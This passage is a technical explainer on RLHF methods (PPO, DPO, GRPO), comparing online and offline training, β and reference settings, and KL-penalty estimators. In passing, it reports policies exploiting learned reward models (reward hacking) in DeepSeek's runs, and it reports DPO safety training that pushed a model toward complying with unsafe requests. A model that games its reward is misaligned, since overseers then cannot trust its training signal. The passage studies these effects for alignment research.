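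With PPO, a developer can also improve the reward model separately from the policy, but a better reward model doesn't guarantee a much better policy. Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion. When each model chose the best of 16 responses from the starting model, using the larger one raised the average score on open-ended tasks from 56.9 to 61.1. After PPO training, the overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 53% to 58%.

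Extra unlabelled prompts helped when they matched the test. PPO reached 62% on GSM8K, up from 46% for the starting model, when it used prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. A broader mixture of extra mathematics and coding prompts gave no overall improvement.

Their experiments with Llama 3 8B are harder to interpret. In their discussion, they describe DPO as better than PPO on this model, but the published averages are 64.1 for DPO and 64.9 or higher for two of the three PPO runs (64.9 and 65.8). Only the third PPO run, which used the mixed prompts, scored lower than DPO, at 58.9.

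### Fresh samples and fixed datasets

PPO differs from DPO in both its loss and its data, so these comparisons do not show which difference matters more. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) kept the loss fixed and changed only the source of the responses. It used IPO, the squared loss described earlier, on four tasks: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. The offline version trained on a fixed dataset. The online version sampled pairs from the current policy, and a preference model trained on the same dataset picked the winner of each pair.

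An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human raters, relabelling all the data and evaluating the trained policies on 2,048 prompts. Most policies had 770 million parameters. Tang and colleagues searched over learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline version, but used one setting for the online version. Even so, the online version generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on every task. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness.

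One possible explanation is that online training sees a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on the result. Training on the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run exactly. After shuffling, they gave little improvement over the ordinary offline dataset, except on Chatbot Arena. Light shuffling did no harm, so the samples must come from a recent policy, but not necessarily the current one.

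The dataset's response quality did not explain the gap either. Tang and colleagues built a dataset in which both responses in each pair came from a policy with a very high win rate, taken from the end of online training. An offline policy trained on it improved only slightly on the starting model. Datasets worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

Tang and colleagues say existing theory does not predict the failure of the high-quality data, because they take the theory to imply an improvement over whichever policy wrote the data. But in the Gibbs formula the policy improves on the reference, which here was the weaker starting model. Comparisons between two excellent responses also give no direct evidence that either is better than an ordinary response.

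The gap between online and offline policies persisted on most tasks under a simpler loss that trains the policy to imitate the better of two responses. It narrowed only slowly as the policies grew to 11 billion parameters. Ranking accuracy did not explain the gap, since the online policies wrote better responses but ranked fewer than half of the dataset's pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 70% for the offline policies. Rafailov and colleagues had found a similarly weak link between ranking accuracy and response quality when they studied summaries.

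### Why a separate reward model can help

It is puzzling that training a reward model first helps at all. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's choices than the comparisons that trained it, and sampling from the policy adds no new human judgements. With the same networks and exact optimisation, training through a reward model and training directly on the comparisons should produce the same policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, looked for an explanation by removing as many other differences between the two methods as they could.

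One study compared offline and online DPO by training Pythia models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Both methods used the same DPO loss, hyperparameters and number of gradient steps. For online DPO, the researchers trained a reward model from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and paired the highest-reward summary with the lowest. Online DPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used only part of the data. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO.

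Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- If redundant samples simply make optimisation easier, more of them should help. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO hardly changed the win rate.
- If reward models benefit more than policies from varied data, a narrow dataset should remove the advantage. They built one from the starting model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online DPO still improved the offline DPO model.
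- If reward models generalise better, they should rank unfamiliar responses more accurately. This was true, but ordinary reward models also ranked held-out pairs from the familiar distribution better than DPO's implicit reward did. The explanation therefore leaves open why they learn better in the first place.

Their own hypothesis is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. To judge a path through a maze, a reward model needs to learn only that reaching the exit without crossing a wall beats anything else, whereas a policy must learn which way to turn at every square. If networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, the reward model will become accurate with less data than the policy. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies, including those that fit the comparisons but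 are optimal only for complicated rewards.

In the earlier token-by-token example, the Gibbs policy makes "The" less likely, although the best response begins with it. The probability the policy gives each token must therefore reflect what usually follows that token. DPO has to learn this from comparisons of whole responses. A reward model only has to score the three finished responses, and sampling shows what usually follows "The".

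If the hypothesis is right, online DPO's advantage over offline DPO should disappear when writing a summary is as easy as judging one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they limited summaries to two words, less than a tenth of the earlier maximum, and online DPO then raised the win rate by only about 1 point over offline DPO. Next, they replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores how closely a summary matches the wording of a human-written one. Computing this score requires the human-written summary, so a model that could compute it could also copy that summary. Online DPO gave no improvement in this test.

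Both results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit simpler explanations. Two-word summaries leave far fewer responses outside the data, so an explanation based on data coverage would also predict a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have learned the score badly, and a bad reward model would not help under any explanation. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap closes with unlimited data, but the gap did not narrow as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues reply that learning to write summaries directly would need far more comparisons than the dataset contains.

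They also play down the role of the KL penalty, since both versions used the same regulariser. But the DPO loss constrains only the responses in its training pairs. Online pairs contain responses the policy is likely to write, so the same loss may restrain the policy more effectively. When online DPO started from the offline DPO model, that model also became the reference. This allowed the policy to move further from the original reference, which could explain some of the improvement in that test, but not the gap when both versions started from the same fine-tuned model.

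### Varying β and the reference in DPO

Comparisons of algorithms usually fix β at one conventional value. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, varied β for two 7-billion-parameter models. They trained the models on 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which were scored by GPT-4 rather than by humans. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as both judge and opponent.

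| β | Mistral 7B | Tülu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 10.5% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | Degenerate text |

Earlier projects had used β = 0.1 for both models, and the best values in this comparison were five to ten times smaller. The exact optimum is uncertain, because the benchmark has only 804 prompts and a win rate of 16% has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points. The collapse of Tülu 2 at β = 0.005 is much clearer. Lowering β brings small gains at first, but lowering it further risks a collapse.

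Liu and colleagues also measured how often the Mistral policy gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. It did so for 43.5% of held-out pairs before DPO, and this rose to 49.5% at β = 0.1, 60.5% at 0.01 and 70.4% at 0.005. The Gibbs formula predicts this direction of change, since a smaller β lets the reward override more of the reference's odds. But the policy with the highest ranking accuracy had a lower win rate than the other DPO policies. At small β, the probabilities of a few tokens changed by extreme amounts, which Liu and colleagues think makes the model unstable.

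The best β presumably depends on how reliable the reward is, because departing from the reference is less risky when the reward is more accurate. In their PPO experiments, Ivison and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter reward model worked well with KL penalties that were too weak for the 13-billion-parameter one.

Liu and colleagues also tried dropping the reference, which is equivalent to using a uniform one, so that a response's log-probability alone served as its implicit reward. This did not beat DPO with a well-chosen β. In a third set of experiments, they replaced the usual reference with a more capable model. This improved the trained model only when it was similar to the new reference, perhaps in architecture or pre-training data, though the two did not need to share a vocabulary.

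Using a stronger reference model in DPO changes the Gibbs policy that training aims for. It also means that the policy no longer starts equal to the reference, so the initial margins reflect every difference between the two models, including differences that have nothing to do with quality. This could be why an unrelated reference doesn't help.

### When preferred responses become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so a preferred response can become less likely during training, which researchers call likelihood displacement. Tang and colleagues found that the average log-probability of the dataset's preferred responses fell in all their experiments, and most in offline runs. Liu and colleagues also found that DPO generally lowered token probabilities.

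Some of this decline is unavoidable. Suppose that the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the reference. The average log-ratio over all the responses is then −KL(π_ref || π), which is never positive. If the preferred responses' average log-ratio is higher than the rejected ones' by m, then

average log-ratio of preferred responses = m/2 − KL(π_ref || π).

With a divergence of 10 nats and m = 8, the log-probability of preferred responses falls by 6 nats on average, and that of rejected responses falls by 14. This holds for any policy with those two values, regardless of the training algorithm. The fixed data in Tang's experiments roughly meet the condition, because the starting model had trained on the dataset's responses. That would explain why the fall also appeared in online training.

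A fall in the preferred response's probability is not always harmful, because the effect depends on which responses gain the lost probability. In the running example, B beats A 73% of the time, but the Gibbs policy at β = 0.25 reduces B's probability from 30% to 5% because C is even better.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports experiments in which training a model on preference pairs to refuse unsafe requests could make it less safe, because probability moved from the preferred responses to responses with the opposite meaning. The proposed cause of this shift is that the preferred and rejected responses are too similar.

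A made-up model shows how similarity can do this. It answers an unsafe request with one of three words and has only one adjustable number, t. Each word's probability is proportional to exp(t × s), where s is 1 for "Sure", −1 for "Sorry" and −1.2 for "No". At t = 0, each word has a probability of one third. A rater prefers "Sorry" to "No", so DPO must widen the gap between them, which it can do only by raising t. At t = 2, the probabilities are as follows.

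| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" (preferred) | 33.3% | 1.8% |
| "No" (rejected) | 33.3% | 1.2% |
| "Sure" | 33.3% | 97.0% |

With β = 1, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.513, but the model now almost always agrees to the request. The two refusals are so similar that the change that slightly separates them also strongly favours "Sure". A real network has many more ways to separate two responses, so it won't necessarily fail this way.

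*Unintentional Unalignment* identifies such pairs in advance with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which it derives from the network's internal representations of the two responses. Removing pairs with high length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of safety. Similarly, when Xu and colleagues removed SafeRLHF pairs in which both responses were unsafe, DPO's safety rate rose from 71.8% to 80.8%, although they did not measure whether likelihood displacement had caused the lower rate. Likelihood displacement may also explain the meaningless programs on CodeContests, since a correct program and an incorrect one can be nearly identical.

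Several other methods add a supervised loss that directly raises the preferred response's probability. In the three-word model, if both terms have equal weight, the supervised term at first pushes t down six times as strongly as the DPO term pushes it up. But Tang and colleagues warn that this loss is undesirable when both responses are poor, because it trains the model to imitate the better of two bad answers.

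## How released models set the reference and the penalty

Developers releasing a model must choose an algorithm, a reference and a β, usually without trying every alternative, so technical reports show what they chose but rarely what another choice would have done. Developers of closed models publish few such settings. The table covers eight models. The DeepSeek rows draw on the company's own reports, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The last row covers a small research model that learns to use tools, described in *DeepTool* (2026). The details of the three DPO models come from Lambert. A blank cell doesn't mean the developers had no such setting.

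| Model | Method | Reference policy | β | Reference reset | Who writes the training responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | DPO or variant | | | | Partly the model itself |
| SmolLM 3 | DPO or variant | | | | Two other models |
| Olmo 3 | DPO or variant | | | | Two other models |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GRPO | | | | The model itself |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | Recent copy of the policy | 0.001 | Every 400 steps | The model itself |
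| DeepSeek-R1 | GRPO | Recent copy of the policy | 0.001 | Every 400 steps | The model itself |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GRPO | | Varies by domain, sometimes 0 | | The model itself |
| DeepTool | GRPO | None in effect | 0 | | The model itself |

### Preference pairs in DPO recipes

Developers disagree about which models should write the responses in preference pairs. Tülu 3 and other projects from late 2024 mixed the model's own responses with those of other models, so that training would act on text the model produces. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, used Qwen 3 32B for every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B for every rejected one. Lambert links this to Delta Learning, a theory that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. The Tülu approach fits Tang and colleagues' finding that fixed datasets worked better when they included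 the starting model's responses. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 turned out well, but this doesn't refute the finding, because their developers changed many other things too.

If the larger model's response is always labelled as preferred, the labels are unanimous by construction and DPO has no finite optimum. The learning rate and length of training then determine how far the policy moves. This may partly explain why, as Lambert recalls, DPO caught on only after developers found that it needed surprisingly low learning rates.

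### Changes to the DPO loss

A common change to DPO is to divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. Plain DPO sums each log-ratio over tokens, so a shift of 0.01 nats per token contributes 4 nats in a 400-token response but only 0.4 in a 40-token one. Dividing by length stops long responses from dominating the margin. It also changes the scale of β, so for two responses of 500 tokens each, β = 5 in the normalised loss is equivalent to β = 0.01 in the plain loss.

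The normalised loss has a different target. The implicit reward is now (β/|y|) log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], where |y| is the length, and inverting it gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(|y| (r(x,y) − c(x))/β),

where c(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two responses with the same reward, one twice as long as the other. The longer one's log-ratio is twice as large, so responses with equal reward no longer keep their reference odds, as they would under the Gibbs policy.

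A second change is the supervised term mentioned in the previous section, which counters likelihood displacement. Lambert, in *Regularization*, gives a version with the loss

−log σ(u) − (α/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x),

where u is the usual margin and α is the weight on the new term. The DPO part raises the preferred response's log-probability with weight βσ(−u), which is 0.05 at the start if β = 0.1. With α = 1 and a response of 200 tokens, the likelihood part has a constant weight of 0.005. The two are equal once the margin reaches about 2.9. In this example the added term does little at first and takes over late in training, when DPO has nearly stopped working on the pair. It doesn't involve the reference at all, so it too moves the optimum away from the Gibbs policy.

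Plain DPO uses only the label showing which response was preferred, so it treats a slight preference and an overwhelming one alike. Other recipes also use the strength of the preference. Reward-aware preference optimisation puts a reward model's scores into the update. Llama 2's developers did something similar when training their reward model, by requiring a larger gap in reward where raters had reported a larger difference in quality.

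### Keeping, weakening or resetting the penalty

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason by applying reinforcement learning alone to a base model, and added supervised stages for DeepSeek-R1. It used a β of 0.001 for both. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Gibbs policy at that β multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so this policy is practically the reference restricted to its correct answers.

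The effective penalty was weaker still, because GRPO as used for R1 divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. If one of 16 answers is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24, and dividing by it has the same effect as lowering β to 0.00024. The formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the same β would give a stronger penalty there.

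R1's developers also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the policy can diverge greatly from the original reference over thousands of steps, and that periodic updates balance exploration against stability. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps therefore used 26 references in turn. By the earlier result on repeated updates, each reset lowers the effective temperature, so the run as a whole did not target the Gibbs policy for the original model. KLPO goes further by using the policy that generated the data as the reference.

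Such a weak penalty left room for the writing to drift. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the developers left the general penalty unchanged and added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, although their ablation showed that this reward slightly reduced performance.

DeepSeek-V3.2 kept the KL term but varied its strength by domain, because different domains benefited from different amounts. Its report says that a weak penalty or none "can yield improved performance" in mathematics, but it doesn't compare scores with and without the penalty. DeepTool includes the KL term in its formula but sets the coefficient to zero.

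Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*, training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with β from 0.05 to 1. In both setups that trained stably, lower β gave higher scores. This agrees with DeepSeek's experience, at least where a program can check the answer. The penalty is less necessary in those cases because the policy can't gain much by finding text that a learned reward model would overrate.

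R1's developers were much more careful with learned rewards. They used none for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. In the final reinforcement-learning stage, they used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, since training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. In effect they relied on early stopping, which yielded as much true reward as a KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

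The penalty can also stabilise asynchronous training, in which responses come from old copies of the policy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic game at three levels of delay. Runs without a penalty were unstable, but a suitably implemented penalty with β = 0.005 steadied them. A program computed the reward, so the penalty was not compensating for an unreliable reward model. Crediting earlier work by Bartoldson and colleagues, they add that regularly resetting the reference can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

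### What limits movement without a penalty

If β is zero, any policy that always answers correctly is optimal, and the final policy depends on the path training takes. Several features of the recipe still restrict that path.

PPO and GRPO clip the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. With the usual ε = 0.2, the objective stops rewarding a further rise in a token's probability once it has grown by 20%. This limits how much the policy changes on each batch, but not how far it can move from the reference over many batches, because each batch starts from the updated policy. After 25 batches with a 20% rise in each, a token's probability would be 95 times its original value.

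Even clipping may have no effect. *DeepTool* presents it as the safeguard against excessive deviation from the reference policy, but gives the objective for a single update per batch. With only one update, the current policy is still identical to the one that generated the batch when the gradient is computed, so the ratio is exactly 1 and clipping never acts. R1 used an ε of 10 in its first stage of reinforcement learning, which lets a token's probability rise elevenfold before clipping begins. Its developers report that a lower value cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable.

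The upper and lower limits can also differ. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares a range of 0.1 in both directions with one that allows a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.28. Reward and response length were similar, but policy entropy followed very different trends. A higher upper limit lets the probability of rare tokens rise further, which could help preserve variety.

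For V3.2, DeepSeek also discarded some stale data. It dropped a response if the response scored below its group's average and the current policy was already much less likely to produce it than the policy that sampled it. This rule again measures distance from the sampling policy, so it steadies each update without tying the model to its starting point.

Learning rates are small (3 × 10⁻⁶ for R1 and 10⁻⁶ in Shah and colleagues' experiments). Group-based rewards also stop the policy from moving on prompts it has mastered. If all 16 answers are correct, none is better than average, so the advantages are zero.

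Finally, training on the model's own samples seems to favour solutions close to the starting model. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that among policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach ones with a small KL divergence from the starting model. The divergence on the new task also predicted how much the model forgot about earlier tasks, with an R² of 0.96. A developer who drops the KL penalty therefore still has good reason to monitor the divergence.

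### Estimating the KL from samples

The plain estimate of the KL, introduced in the first section, is the log-ratio of a sampled response, −log ρ, where ρ = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x). It is correct on average, but it is noisy, and it is negative whenever the reference gives the response more probability than the policy does.

GRPO normally uses

ρ − 1 − log ρ,

which is never negative because log ρ ≤ ρ − 1. The average of ρ under the policy is the sum of the reference's probabilities, which is 1, so the extra ρ − 1 averages to zero and the estimate is still correct on average. A third estimate, ½(log ρ)², is close to the truth when the two policies are similar. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, credit the last two to John Schulman, who never formally published them.

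In the running example, a policy that gives A, B and C a probability of one third each has a divergence of 0.241 nats from the reference. The three estimates follow.

| Response | Plain | Always-positive | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.588 | 0.212 | 0.173 |
| B | 0.105 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| C | 1.204 | 0.504 | 0.725 |
| Average | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.301 |
| Standard deviation | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

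The always-positive estimate has the right average and much less noise than the plain one, so it is a good choice for reporting the KL. Training, however, depends on the gradient of the KL rather than its value.

### Why an accurate value can give the wrong gradient

Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each response and how often each response appears. A program that differentiates the estimate on a batch of samples accounts only for the first effect, and the part it misses can be the whole gradient.

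The derivative of the plain estimate is ∇ log π(y|x), which averages to zero under the policy because probabilities sum to one. Including the plain estimate in the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty, whatever the value of β.

For the always-positive estimate, the average derivative is the gradient of the forward divergence, KL(π_ref || π). Tang and Munos point out that this restraint is accidental. It comes entirely from the ρ − 1 term, which was added only to reduce noise. Doubling that term would double the penalty's strength without changing the average estimate.

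The squared estimate is a biased estimate of KL(π || π_ref), but the average of its derivative, log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] ∇ log π(y|x), is exactly the gradient of KL(π || π_ref).

GRPO in its usual form therefore doesn't target the Gibbs policy, even with a fixed reference. In the running example at β = 1, with whole responses as actions and unscaled rewards, its target is the forward-KL optimum found earlier, which gives C 48% instead of the Gibbs policy's 34%. Tang and Munos confirmed this in simulations with 100 possible actions, where training with the always-positive estimate approached the forward-KL optimum. The mismatch is greater for text because the program sums the forward divergences of individual tokens over text generated by the policy, and this sum isn't the gradient of any divergence between whole responses.

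How much this matters depends on how far the policy is from its reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, once with the correct KL gradient and once with the usual GRPO one. Both gave similar curves of reward against KL, presumably because the two directions of the divergence nearly agree when the policies are close. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so that the policy started far from its reference. The correct gradient steadily reduced KL(π || π_ref), while the usual one made little progress. Long reasoning runs may resemble the second case, but Tang and Munos didn't test one.

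### Reward or loss

The developer can also choose where to put the KL estimate. Lambert notes that standard RLHF subtracts it from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss. When the estimate is part of the reward, the program treats it as a fixed number and adjusts how often the model gives each response accordingly. Differentiating the estimate leaves out this effect. Shah and colleagues tried both placements.

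| Estimate | Placement | What the gradient penalises on average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Reward | KL(π \|\| π_ref) | Stable |
| Plain | Loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| Always-positive | Reward | KL(π \|\| π_ref) − KL(π_ref \|\| π) | Collapsed |
| Always-positive | Loss | Forward KL of each token | Stable |

The third row gives the divergence for a whole response treated as one action, which may explain why those runs collapsed. In the first section's two-outcome example, the divergence between a policy of (0.9, 0.1) and a uniform reference is 0.368 nats from policy to reference and 0.511 nats in the other direction. The difference is −0.143, but it would be zero if the policy copied the reference, so following this gradient drives the policy away from it.

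Of the two stable setups, the plain estimate in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions outside its training domain. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the correct gradient. But they compared the setups at equal β, and lower β gave higher scores in both, so a penalty that was weaker in practice could explain part of the gain. Tang and Munos compared correct and incorrect gradients at equal KL and found little difference as long as the policy stayed close to the reference.

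DeepSeek had a separate reason for leaving the penalty out of the reward, where it would accumulate over the response and might discourage long reasoning. With β = 0.001 and an average log-ratio of 0.1 nats per token, a response of 10,000 tokens would lose 1 point, which equals the reward for a correct answer. But the divergence in the Gibbs formula accumulates in the same way. Tang and Munos consider it an error to ignore a token's effect on later divergence, although the omission helped DeepSeek's model write longer answers.

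By V3.2, DeepSeek had changed the estimate itself. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the usual gradient gives too much weight to a token that the policy makes much less likely than the reference does. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.0001, then ρ is 1,000, and the gradient raises the token's log-probability with a weight of about 1,000. The correct weight is log 1,000, or 6.9. A few such tokens can dominate a batch, and the paper attributes to them noisy updates that gradually degrade the model's text.

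The correction multiplies the always-positive estimate by π_θ/π_old, where π_old is the policy that generated the token. The samples now come from a distribution that doesn't depend on the parameters, so differentiating the product captures both effects of a change in the policy. Each token's gradient becomes

(π_θ/π_old) log [π_θ/π_ref] ∇ log π_θ,

which has the correct average for the KL at that token. The factor matters even when the two policies are equal, because its value is then 1 but its derivative isn't zero. The correction still leaves out a token's effect on the divergence of later tokens, so it doesn't bring back the pressure towards short answers.

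The KL penalty is harder to estimate for models that generate text by diffusion, refining many tokens together instead of writing from left to right. Their developers can only approximate the probability of a response, and the always-positive estimate of the KL exponentiates any error in the log-probability. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that this estimate made training unstable. With the plain estimate, the measured KL fell below zero and the gradients grew without control, as one might expect from a term that imposes no penalty on average. Training was smooth only with the squared estimate, whose value is biased.
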